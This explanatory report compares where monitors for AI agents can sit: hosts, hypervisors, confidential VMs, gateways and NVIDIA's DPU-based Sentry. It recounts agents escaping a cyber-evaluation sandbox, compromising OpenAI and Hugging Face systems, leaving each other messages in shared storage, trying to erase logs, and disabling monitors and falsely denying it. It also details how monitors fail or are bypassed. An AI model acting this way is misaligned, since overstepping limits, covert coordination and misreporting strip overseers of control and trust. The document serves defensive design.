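Separate processor cores can have more control over the system they monitor than either kind of coprocessor has. In Guillotine, a hypervisor proposed by Mickens and colleagues, the monitor's cores can halt a model core, read and change its registers, run it one instruction at a time or switch it off. This would remove Copilot's main weakness, since the monitor could stop the model core before reading its memory. But Guillotine needs specially designed processors.

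### Gateways

A gateway, a separate machine on the only network route out of the server, can prevent harm that a memory reader would only report. It does the same job as OpenShell's proxy, but the server's kernel cannot control it. If the gateway also holds the password to the company's email account, a compromised server can't email the customer database without the gateway's approval.

The gateway inspects the same message that it forwards, so the kernel can't show the gateway a harmless request and send a different one, as it could with the monitor on the server. But the gateway can't detect actions that produce no traffic, such as an agent deleting the database from the server's own disk.

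Encrypted traffic is a problem too, unless the gateway is one end of the encrypted connection. Some limits still work when the gateway can't read a word. Suppose the customer database takes up 20 gigabytes and the gateway lets the server send at most 10 megabytes an hour to the internet. Copying out the whole database would take

$$\frac{20{,}000 \text{ MB}}{10 \text{ MB per hour}} = 2{,}000 \text{ hours},$$

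or about 83 days, however well the agent disguised the data. The limit does almost nothing for small secrets, because a password would fit into the first second's traffic.

A data diode is a stricter kind of gateway, with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data cannot travel back. A company could use one to copy the monitor's log to a recorder. An adversary on the server could still send false or malformed entries, but could not get a reply from the recorder or read what it had stored.

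### NVIDIA Sentry

Sentry combines a gateway with a memory reader on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system, separate from the host's. NVIDIA (2026) announced it on 28 September, after AI developers reported that agents had broken out of test environments and that some had misreported what they did. NVIDIA compares agents to web pages, arguing that the web became safer because browsers stopped trusting the code in pages, not because web developers promised to behave.

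In the kind of agent Sentry is meant for, a program on a server runs the tools, and a language model elsewhere decides which tool to use next. In the design that NVIDIA (2026) described in October, the program runs on the company's Vera processors, and a BlueField-4 DPU is the server's only path to the model. Every tool call from the model therefore has to pass through the DPU to reach the server.

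A DPU is well placed to monitor an agent because it receives the model's requests before the server's kernel does. Suppose the agent has taken over the kernel and the model issues a request to email the customer database. The kernel cannot replace this with a request to read a test file before it reaches the DPU. If a classifier on the DPU gave the original request its proper score of 0.93, the DPU could drop the message before it reached the server.

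The DPU could also cut the connection to the model, leaving the program on the server without further instructions, but anything the agent had already written and started would keep running. A request to run a script also reveals little about what the script does. And a compromised kernel could send the model false results, so the model might base its requests on events that never happened.

The traffic proxy, DOCA Tower, is based on Envoy, a widely used open-source proxy, and inspects messages in both directions. According to the October post's summary, which NVIDIA generated with a language model, Tower acts as one end of each encrypted connection, so it can read the text and check requests against the operator's rules. Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries* says that Sentry can verify identities and control access to data, tools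 and services. Operators can also use specialised AI models to look for unusual behaviour, according to *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* from the German technology site Hardwareluxx.

The memory reader, DOCA Argus, works much as Copilot did. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes how Argus uses direct memory access to read the host's kernel records, at intervals the operator sets, and turns them into lists of processes, files and connections. It raises an alert if, for example, it finds a hidden process or a container running a program that wasn't in its original image. Argus needs a description of the host's particular kernel to interpret the memory, and the administrator may have to produce a new description after a kernel update.

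Argus reads only kernel records, which NVIDIA presents as a privacy protection. But none of the alerts in the guide would reveal a changed number in a program's data, so a monitor on the host would look normal even if somebody had raised its threshold from 0.8 to 1.1. The guide describes an earlier version of Argus that supported only x86 processors. Vera is an Arm processor, so Sentry needs a newer version, whose limits may differ.

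Argus reports what it finds to other security software. Lockwood, an outside commentator, contrasts it with the BlueField-4 functions that intercept files and network traffic and can refuse a request as well as report it. Sentry's quarantine appears to use such functions, since Hardwareluxx describes it as blocking access or interrupting an agent's communication. Quarantine would keep the agent from sending the database anywhere, but it might not protect a copy on the server's own disk, which the agent can damage without going through the card.

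### NVIDIA's claims about speed and tampering

According to NVIDIA, Sentry contains threats "in milliseconds". In a separate post, NVIDIA claims that attackers cannot tamper with or bypass the policies BlueField enforces. NVIDIA also claims to detect threats up to 1,000 times faster than software that monitors a host without being installed on it. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of these claims. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* attributes the milliseconds figure to NVIDIA and describes Sentry as a safety net rather than a universal off switch. Hardwareluxx leaves open whether Sentry can reliably detect every kind of unwanted behaviour.

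A few milliseconds is plausible for the final step, when the card already has a verdict and only has to block some traffic. Reaching the verdict may take much longer. The language model in Son's kernel monitor took about a third of a second per tool call, though on different hardware. If Argus scanned the host every ten seconds, about five seconds would pass on average before it examined a change. Fixed rules in the proxy are much quicker, but they detect only what they were written to detect.

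Tetrate, which sells software based on Envoy, has measured the speed of one part of such a system, encryption. Its *Doubling Envoy Throughput on NVIDIA BlueField* reports that one core of the previous card, BlueField-3, handled 6.6 gigabits of encrypted traffic a second, and 13.6 after Tetrate modified Envoy to use the card's encryption hardware. At the higher rate, a 10-kilobyte tool call would take about six microseconds. Short messages are less efficient than the 5-megabyte payloads Tetrate used, but even a much slower rate would hardly delay an agent that exchanges text with a model. The result covers only encryption, not whether Sentry blocks the right things.

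### Traffic that goes around the card

The design depends on all traffic passing through the DPU, but some data-centre connections bypass it. WWT, a company that installs such systems, explains that GPUs in the same rack exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink without going through a DPU. Some customers also connect their training machines with InfiniBand, a fast alternative to Ethernet. That traffic passes through other network cards, though Argus still gathers some information about it. All agent traffic between racks over Ethernet goes through a BlueField-4.

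NVIDIA's BlueField Astra partly addresses this by letting the DPU manage those other cards without relying on the host's operating system (NVIDIA). The DPU can then decide which machines may communicate, but this doesn't let it read what they send, so a classifier on the DPU would have no content to score on those links.

Whether the monitored path is the only one also depends on the particular installation. Sentry is part of a reference design and needs supported hardware, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*. A technician who later adds a second network card to a server could give its agent a route around the monitor. Mickens and colleagues recommended regular inspections for new hardware, in case a model had persuaded somebody to install it.

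### Physical disconnects

A device that physically separates a network cable from its socket doesn't depend on the host's software or on any judgement about the traffic. Guillotine, a design by Mickens and colleagues, includes such a disconnect for when milder restrictions aren't enough. On "probation", a model has fewer inputs and outputs, or the system logs more of the model's activity. When the system is "severed", the model can't communicate at all, but its processor cores still have power so that the monitor can examine their memory. If Guillotine's hypervisor fails one of its own checks, it restarts with the model offline, so the design is fail-closed. Important decisions need a vote among several administrators, so persuading one of them isn't enough.

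A hardware disconnect still needs a trigger. In OpenAI's September incident, the monitor raised an alarm but the training run didn't stop. A relay wired to that alarm would also have failed if the signal had never reached it. A safer design keeps the agent connected only while the monitor keeps signaling that all is well, so a broken wire or a failed monitor disconnects the agent. The company then has to accept an outage whenever the monitor crashes.

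Disconnecting also can't recover data that has already left, or stop a copy of the agent running elsewhere. It interrupts service for a business that needs its agents online, and an administrator who has cut off paying customers over a false alarm may wait longer next time. OpenAI's offline training environment avoids the decision of whether to disconnect by excluding the live internet from the start, but a company whose agents answer customers' emails can't do that.

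### The device's own software

Moving a monitor to a DPU replaces the host's kernel with the DPU's kernel in the monitor's trusted computing base. This helps because the agent has no account on the DPU and can't run programs there. But the proxy on the DPU still has to process messages from the agent, so a flaw in the proxy could give the agent a foothold on the DPU.

The monitor may have to share the card with a lot of other software. NVIDIA describes a network routing service that runs in a container on the BlueField's processor cores. Argus also runs in a container, which needs full privileges to read all of the host's memory. A proxy that decrypts every conversation also holds a great deal of confidential text. An adversary who took over the card would therefore gain more than one who took over the monitor on the example server. Copilot did far less, so it better met Anderson's third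 requirement, that a reference monitor be small enough to verify.

The host may still have some influence over the card. The Argus guide includes instructions for changing a host setting that can prevent the card from reading memory, which suggests that a compromised kernel could block those reads. Argus has an error message for failing to collect information, so the operator might notice the failure. Earlier BlueField cards have a mode that stops the host's administrator from managing the card, but the owner has to choose it.

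Someone also has to update the card and change its rules, usually over a network. The credentials for this may cover thousands of cards, which makes them a more valuable target than any one server. Interfaces of this kind have failed before. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in AMI's server management firmware that let them bypass the login. Several server manufacturers use that firmware, which runs on a separate chip that the host's operating system doesn't control.

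Hardwareluxx points out that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them. Even for a buyer who trusts NVIDIA, a flaw in code or credentials shared by both products could affect both at once.

### Industrial safety systems and the Triton attack

Chemical plants and refineries have used separate safety hardware for decades. A process control system keeps temperatures and pressures where the operators want them. A safety instrumented system does nothing most of the time, but shuts the process down if, say, the pressure in a tank passes a fixed limit. It normally has its own sensors, controllers and valves. The two systems are separate because a fault in the control system may itself drive up the pressure, and that fault must not also disable the shutdown. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems, designers are expected to preserve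 this independence.

The arrangement resembles an agent and its monitor. The control system is complicated and changes often, while the safety system is simple and has the authority to stop it. But engineers designed the separation mainly to guard against accidents, and an intruder can deliberately attack both systems.

In 2017, intruders attacked the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malicious software later named Triton. The controllers, made by Schneider Electric, were separate devices with their own processors and memory. But engineers programmed them from a workstation that the intruders could reach over the plant's networks. Once the intruders controlled that workstation, they could reprogram the safety controllers without breaking the separation between the controllers and the process control system.

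Each controller also had a physical key switch that could prevent reprogramming, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed changes. With the switch in the locked position, the network connection would have been much less useful to the intruders.

The controllers did fail safely. The intruders' activity set off emergency shutdowns in June and August 2017, and investigators found the malicious software after the second. Nobody was hurt. But the shutdowns seem to have resulted from the intruders' mistakes, and a more careful attack might have left the plant running without its protection. Safety controllers act so rarely that the operators might not have noticed until the pressure rose and the controllers failed to act.

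A DPU is more exposed than those controllers were, because it handles traffic from the agent all day and its rules change much more often. A safety controller may run the same program for years, whereas an OpenShell administrator might approve a new website while the agent is working, so having someone turn a key at the data centre for every change would be impractical. A company could instead put the few rules that should hardly ever change, such as the limit on how much data may leave the server, behind a physical switch, and manage the rest over a network that neither the agent's servers nor the office computers can reach.

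## The case that isolation is not the main constraint

People who consider isolation secondary argue that other faults matter more in practice than a compromised kernel. A monitor on its own device, with its rules locked behind a physical switch, can still fail if the company configures it badly or leaves some workloads unmonitored. The monitor can also misclassify a harmful call as safe, or its policy can allow a service that an agent can misuse.

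Suppose a monitor covers a share $c$ of an agent's activity and recognises a harmful action with probability $j$. Let $r$ be the probability that an alarm leads to action in time, and $i$ the probability that nobody has tampered with the monitor or its data. If these are independent, the probability of stopping a harmful action is

$$P(\text{stopped}) = c\,j\,r\,i.$$

The illustrative values $c = 0.8$, $j = r = 0.9$ and $i = 0.95$ give a result of 62%. Perfect isolation ($i = 1$) would raise this to 65%. Full coverage ($c = 1$), with $i$ still at 0.95, would raise it to 77%.

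### Safeguards that were off in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox, reached the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The evaluation, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full capability. The models also ran without two other production safeguards: the system prompt, whose standing instructions encourage a deployed model to stay within bounds, and auto-review, in which a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions.

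OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents but did not run on these evaluations. Their $c$ was zero, so better isolation would have made no difference to them.

Later tests suggest that the missing safeguards would have helped. OpenAI found that its production system prompt and harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run that OpenAI tested. But a model can ignore a prompt, and a hundredfold reduction still leaves some attempts. If models had tried to compromise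 infrastructure in one run in ten before, they would still try in one in a thousand afterwards.

### The permitted package service

The sandboxes in the incident had no direct internet access. Agents still needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, an internally hosted package manager that fetched packages from the internet for them. This was a reasonable way to reduce outside connections, but it gave the agents access to a complicated program with its own internet connection. When one agent tried to connect directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agents got out mainly through flaws in Artifactory, which the policy allowed them to use.

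Some of the misuse didn't require a flaw. The sandboxes kept the agents' processes apart, but OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for Artifactory, so they could all write to the same storage. They left one another messages in its files, which meant that agents that were supposed to work separately could share what they had found.

A monitor that checked only whether each request went to an approved service would have allowed these messages, no matter how well it was protected. Airlock, the design that puts an agent and its supervisor in two protected virtual machines, excludes misuse of permitted services from its threat model.

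OpenAI concludes that every security goal needs several independent, overlapping controls, because agents may find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines and limits network access both at the sandbox and across the wider cluster. It is also restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can reach, and has removed Artifactory from the environment where the incident began. It recommends continually using AI agents to test whether the protections still hold, since unrelated changes can together open an unnoticed gap.

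### Alarms that didn't lead to a shutdown

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run misusing Artifactory. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and fixed the flaws it had found. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents regained internet access the next day.

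OpenAI says the people leading the July response did not know how significant the agents' communication was. The alarms had worked, so the weak factor was $r$, the chance that an alarm leads to action in time. The September incident, in which the training run failed to stop automatically, had a similar weakness, but Business Today reports that a person began reviewing that alert within three minutes.

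OpenAI now expects responders to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Responders therefore have to justify continuing a run, whereas in June the run continued because nobody had seen enough reason to stop it.

### Monitoring that agents could edit

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents doing ordinary engineering work had weakened monitoring they could edit.

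This was a fault of permissions. In Anderson's table of users and files, the cell for the agent and the monitor's settings gave the agent write access when it should have given read access or none. A kernel correctly makes any file change that an account has permission to make, so even a perfectly secure kernel would have enforced this mistake. If the monitor had been in a confidential virtual machine that measured its settings, a verifier could have noticed the change, unless somebody had approved the new measurement in a routine update.

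One remedy is to stop agents from editing the monitoring, or to require approval from somebody outside the task, but this is awkward for coding agents, whose job is to change code that may include the monitoring settings. OpenAI has instructed its auto-review system to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of workload, and to terminate workloads that fall short. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, though OpenAI acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

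OpenAI has also moved its stop command out of the code for individual jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that gives each research job an identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the inference engine, which is the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. An agent therefore can't remove the check by editing its own job's code. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores earlier approvals. If Control Room is unavailable, the inference engine refuses every request. An agent with permission to edit the inference engine could still remove the check, and a program the agent had already started might keep running after the model stopped.

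### OpenAI's replay of the July activity

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the monitoring that OpenAI expanded after the incident. OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity through the new system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. According to Business Today, this was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. Even if responders had taken the full 30 minutes to decide before pausing the evaluation, they would have stopped it more than 29 hours before the breach.

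NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes a monitoring system with four layers. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool calls, and an investigating agent examines suspicious cases in more detail. For sensitive workloads, a fourth automated layer compares the transcript with network records.

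The probes can miss unfamiliar behaviour, so the system also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they didn't flag. If the probes miss all $n$ instances of some behaviour, and the system samples each instance independently, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^n.$$

If each act has a 5% chance of being sampled, the chance of catching at least one is 5% for a single act, 51% for 14 and 90% for 45. Random sampling is therefore good at detecting repeated behavior but poor at detecting one decisive act. OpenAI sends activity from its most advanced training runs and internal coding work directly to the reviewer, without using the probes first.

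A replay can show whether and how quickly a monitor recognises a known sequence of events, but not how well it would recognise a different one. In its investigation, OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in July. If the replayed system included those improvements, it had an advantage that it won't have with a new kind of incident. The recorded agents also couldn't react to the new monitoring, whereas live agents might hide their reasoning or try to interfere with the alarm. The replay also doesn't show whether responders would have stopped the evaluation, which they had declined to do in June.

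Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out that the replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation of it has been published. Outside evidence may follow, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

### Why no monitor can judge every program correctly

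Even a monitor that covered everything would have to decide which programs are dangerous. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can decide this correctly for every program. They model an agent as a language model that uses a computer to run programs and reads the results. Whether a program is dangerous depends on what it computes, so any rewritten version of a dangerous program that computes the same thing is also dangerous.

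A guardrail is "sound" if it blocks every dangerous program and "complete" if it blocks only dangerous ones. Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, implies that no algorithm can be both. Under the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Predicting what an agent will do is impossible in general for a related reason. Suppose an agent runs a harmless program $p$ on an input $x$ and, if $p$ ever finishes, runs a dangerous program $q$. Then

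$$\text{the agent is unsafe on } x \iff p \text{ finishes on } x.$$

A perfect predictor of such agents could therefore determine whether any given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Franco and Gershenson also describe an agent that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of the prediction, so the predictor is always wrong about that agent.

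Lists of forbidden or approved programs don't avoid the problem. A dangerous program has infinitely many equivalent versions, so no finite blocklist contains them all. A list of approved tools fails if it includes an interpreter, such as Python's, that runs other programs. On the example server, a request to run Python on a file names an approved tool, but any danger is in the file.

Real computers have limited memory and agents have limited time, so the question is decidable in principle. The monitor could simulate the agent until it stops or returns to an earlier state. But an agent that remembers only ten 32-bit numbers has $2^{320}$ possible states, or about $2 \times 10^{96}$, far too many to check in the worst case. Franco and Gershenson prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method for solving it is known. They also show that agents that are safe separately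 can be unsafe together, which is relevant to July's message board.

### What remains possible in practice

These results rule out a perfect judge of arbitrary programs, but they don't set a minimum error rate for a good monitor. A monitor that made one mistake in a million calls would be consistent with all of these results. A monitor can also catch every dangerous program if it is allowed to block some harmless ones. In the extreme case it could block everything, but that would make the agent useless.

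A company can also check requests instead of programs. If an agent may send only 20 fixed messages to addresses on a list, a few lines of code can determine exactly whether each email is allowed. A gateway's hourly limit on outgoing data works regardless of what the programs on the server compute. A coding agent must be able to run arbitrary code to be of much use, but the company can let it do so inside a sandbox and apply the simple rules to whatever leaves the sandbox.

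The theorem therefore supports containment more than it may seem to, because if nobody can reliably recognise every dangerous program, it makes sense to limit what any program can reach. The July incident shows how hard that limit is to enforce when a permitted exit is itself a complicated program.

### Combining containment, monitoring and alignment

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI argued against relying on sandboxing alone and for changing the balance of safeguards as a model moves from research to public use. OpenAI emphasises containment during research. When its staff begin to use the model, it tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. For public use, it adds protection against misuse.

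This order makes sense because developers know least about a model's behaviour during training, when the model also has the least need to contact the outside world. An agent that answers customers' emails needs that contact, so developers have to rely less on containment and more on the other safeguards.

Better alignment reduces the number of harmful actions that a monitor has to catch. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, and some may have been impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and earlier training had sometimes rewarded them for finding unintended ways to finish a task. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely. An agent that did either would have had much less reason to leave its sandbox.

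Combining safeguards, like adding watchdogs, helps most when each one fails independently. But in July, OpenAI removed the classifiers, the production prompts and auto-review all from the same evaluation because it wanted to measure full capability.

### Why isolation is still necessary

Supporters of stronger isolation can accept all of this evidence, because it shows that isolation is insufficient, not that it is unnecessary. In the formula for stopping a harmful action, $i$ multiplies all the other terms, so even excellent coverage and judgement do not help if an adversary can alter the monitor. The value of $i$ also depends on whether anyone tries to tamper with the monitor and how capable they are.

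The monitors that might have stopped the agents weren't running during the July incident, so it can't show how well an unprotected monitor would have survived. It does show that the danger was real, because OpenAI reports that agents gained full administrator control of machines beneath their sandboxes. They could have disabled or altered a monitor running there as an ordinary process. Agents have since escaped from virtual machines in tests, so a company can't assume that they won't gain control of the host.

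The replay depended on isolation too. Some of the models had tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. If the models had been able to rewrite those logs, the replay might have tested the new monitoring on a false account of what happened.

OpenAI itself concluded that isolation is still needed. Much of its plan is stronger sandboxes and network boundaries, and it advises other organisations to assume that models may attack "the control environment itself". An agent had little reason to attack monitoring that was switched off, but would have more reason to attack a monitor that covered its work and could stop it.

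## Which safeguard answers which adversary

If isolation is necessary but not sufficient, a company still has to decide where to put its monitor. Supporters of the four remedies mostly agree about what a compromised kernel can do, but they disagree about who the adversary is. A careless agent, an agent that can take over a kernel and a dishonest data-centre owner call for different defences. Supporters also disagree about whether engineers can repair software boundaries faster than AI models find flaws in them, how well a monitor outside the host can interpret activity inside it, and how much money, delay and downtime the protection is worth.

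### Four placements against five attacks

The table shows whether each monitor placement stops each attack. In the hardened host column, the monitor is a separate process under the same kernel as the agent. In the hypervisor column, it runs outside the agent's virtual machine. The trusted execution environment is a confidential virtual machine on the agent's server, and the separate hardware is a gateway or DPU on the server's only network route.

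| Attack on the monitor | Hardened host | Hypervisor | Trusted execution environment | Separate hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption | Yes, until the agent controls the kernel | Yes, until the agent controls the hypervisor or host kernel | Yes, even on a compromised host, unless the processor has a flaw | Yes, unless the device's software has a flaw |
| Termination | Yes, until the agent controls the kernel | Yes, until the agent controls the hypervisor or host kernel | No | Mostly |
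| Input redirection | Yes, until the agent controls the kernel | Only for requests that reach the monitor before the guest kernel | Only for inputs the host cannot forge | Only for traffic that passes through the device |
| Physical access | No | No | Partly | Only if somebody guards the device |
| Misuse of a permitted channel | No | No | No | No |

On a hardened host, the first three protections all depend on one kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel can carry out all three attacks. A hypervisor adds a second boundary for the agent to cross. Son, whose own monitor runs inside a kernel, calls the hypervisor boundary in the Guillotine proposal "substantially harder to break". But a hypervisor is still software, and GPT-5.6-Cyber has escaped from virtual machines in tests.

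A trusted execution environment doesn't prevent the host from terminating the protected machine, because the host still controls when that machine runs. A monitor on its own device is better protected from termination, although a card that draws power from the host can lose power when the host shuts down.

Protection against input redirection depends mainly on whether the traffic itself passes through the monitor. A gateway that forwards the same email it checked has this protection. So does Airlock, by Abdollahi and colleagues, because its supervisor is the agent's only exit. A monitor that only receives copies of requests lacks this protection, however well the processor encrypts the monitor's memory.

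Encrypted memory protects against someone who steals the memory chips but not against someone who installs an interposer. Separate hardware isn't inherently safer against a visitor, who could unplug it or run a cable around it. Its advantage is that a regulator can lock it in their own cabinet, which they can't do with part of the company's processor.

No placement of the monitor stops misuse of a permitted channel, because even an isolated monitor only enforces the policy it has. In July, OpenAI's agents got out through a package manager that they had permission to use. *KNOX* (2026), which proposes a hardware-assisted sandbox for regulators, compares an agent tricked into calling an unplanned tool to a program that jumps to the wrong instruction. Control-flow integrity, a standard defence for ordinary programs, allows jumps only to approved destinations. A similar rule for agents would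 still have allowed the package manager, which was an approved tool. Data-flow integrity instead restricts which inputs can influence which data. On the example server, such a rule could keep anything derived from the customer database out of outgoing email, but the company would have to track that data through every program the agent runs.

### Matching the placement to the adversary

The OpenAI coding agents that weakened monitoring didn't need to attack a kernel. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor*, reports that in two cases they read routine instructions as permission. According to The Vanguard USA, GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor from a user's code because the example it was following had none, then falsely denied it. GPT-6.1 Sol justified turning off automatic security alerts by citing an earlier instruction not to send Slack messages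 to OpenAI's team. Read-only permissions, which an ordinary kernel can enforce, would probably have prevented both.

A hardened host is a reasonable choice for an agent with narrow permissions and little ability to exploit software. If the agent might take over its own kernel, the monitor should at least run outside the agent's virtual machine. If the agent might also take over the host, the monitor should run in a trusted execution environment or on separate hardware.

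Moving the monitor to a DPU adds little protection against an outside intruder who has stolen an administrator's password if that password also manages the DPU. A confidential virtual machine may be enough for a cloud customer who trusts the provider to control physical access to the hardware, but a regulator checking a data centre's owner needs physical custody of some part of the system.

### Fail-closed design

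On the example server, a compromised kernel can stop the monitor and then give a false approval to the program that executes calls. A fail-closed design works better if that program runs somewhere else. Suppose the company moves its email password to a gateway on a separate machine and removes every other route by which the server could send email. An email then goes out as follows:

1. The agent submits the email to the gateway.
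2. The gateway generates a random number and sends it to the monitor with the whole email.
3. The monitor scores the email. If the score is 0.8 or below, it signs an approval.
4. The gateway checks the approval and sends the email. If no valid approval arrives, it sends nothing.

The approval is a signature

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_k\big(H(a) \,\|\, n \,\|\, t\big),$$

where $a$ is the email, $H$ a hash function, $n$ the gateway's random number, $t$ the time when the approval expires, and $k$ the monitor's private key. The hash ties the approval to one email, so an approval for a harmless message doesn't work for the customer database. The random number rules out old approvals, as it does in attestation, provided the gateway accepts each number only once. The expiry time limits how long an adversary can hold an approval back and use it after circumstances have changed. The signature matters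 too. In the experiments in *Ring-0 by Default*, a resumed coding session trusted a forged record.

If the agent kills the monitor, no approvals arrive and the agent can't send email. This holds only if the monitor keeps $k$ where the server's kernel can't read it, such as in a confidential virtual machine or on another device.

*Kairos* also holds each action until a monitor releases it. Its guarantees don't depend on how the agent behaves or how the monitor decides, but they assume that the agent has no other channel to the outside. The gateway in the example controls only email, so an agent that has killed the monitor can still damage files on the server. The company could stop more of the agent's work by also requiring approval for each request to the language model.

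### What failing closed costs

A fail-closed agent works only when every part of the approval process works. Suppose the server, the monitor and the gateway are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently. The server alone would be down for about 9 hours a year. The chance that all three are working is

$$0.999^3 \approx 0.997,$$

which means about 26 hours a year without email.

A second monitor can either shorten the outage or protect against the theft of one key, depending on how the gateway uses it. If either monitor can approve an email, the outage drops to about 18 hours because the two are almost never down together, but an adversary needs only one of the two keys. If the gateway requires both signatures, stealing one key isn't enough, but the outage rises to about 35 hours.

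These figures cover only accidents. An adversary who can stop the monitor can also stop the company's email at will, and the staff may respond by adding an emergency bypass. The trusted computing base then includes any administrator who can switch off the approval requirement during an outage, and that administrator's password. Stopping an agent can also do harm, for instance if it has moved only half of a customer's records from one system to another.

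Failing closed does not protect against false inputs. Suppose the policy lets the agent email an invoice to anyone who has placed an order, and the monitor looks up orders in a database on the server. A compromised kernel can fake an order for an accomplice. The monitor then gives the email a low score and signs a fresh approval for exactly that message, and the gateway sends it because the signature is valid. To prevent this, the company would need to get the order from a system that the server's kernel can't alter, such as the payment provider's records.

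### Two layers and a shared cause

Since every placement has gaps, most designs combine several. Pirch and colleagues argue that agents, like operating systems, need layered defences, and NVIDIA describes the platform that includes Sentry as an enforcement layer spanning software and hardware. As with the watchdogs, a second layer adds less if it fails for the same reasons as the first.

Suppose each of two layers fails to stop 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks. Now suppose that half of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that defeats both layers in 5% of attacks. Let $p$ be each layer's total failure rate and $c$ the rate of the shared cause. In the remaining attacks, each layer fails on its own with probability $(p-c)/(1-c)$, which keeps its total at $p$. The probability that both fail is then

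$$P(\text{both fail}) = c + (1-c)\left(\frac{p-c}{1-c}\right)^2 = c + \frac{(p-c)^2}{1-c}.$$

With $p = 0.10$ and $c = 0.05$, the two-layer failure rate is 0.05 + 0.0026, or about 5.3%. The second layer roughly halves the failure rate, whereas independent layers would have cut it to a tenth. A third layer with the same weakness would lower it only to about 5.0%. Reducing the probability of the shared cause from 5% to 1% would lower the two-layer rate to 1.8%, so removing a common weakness can reduce failures more than buying another product.

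A vendor that supplies both layers may build the same mistake into each, and one administrator account may be able to change the rules of both the sandbox and the gateway. The agent's virtual machine and the monitor's may run on the same version of firmware, so that a single processor flaw exposes both. Classifiers can also share weaknesses, particularly if one is a slightly different version of the other. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that US agencies now advise using several monitoring models, ideally from different families, though different families may still have learned similar blind spots from similar training data.

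A company can estimate how often two layers fail for a shared reason by running the same attacks against each layer separately. If each layer fails against 100 of 1,000 attacks, about 10 attacks would defeat both if the failures were independent. Finding 53 would suggest a common weakness, and the engineers could look for it in those 53 cases. Testing each layer against different attacks would not reveal this overlap.

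### The October 2026 guidance

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

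The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. If an attacker directs the agent, for instance with instructions planted in a document, the agencies exclude its actions because they count as instructed. The definition therefore treats the agent itself as the main adversary, and the agent can cause a control incident without taking over a kernel. Astra's removal of a monitor could qualify as a control incident if it was significant enough. A "near-miss" is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

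NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to give agents only the access their tasks require, discard infrastructure after one use where possible, and keep agents from communicating through unintended channels. Network access should go through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible. Operators should watch especially for ways an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or run a model unmonitored. They should also have a way to stop agents quickly and a policy that automated systems can enforce.

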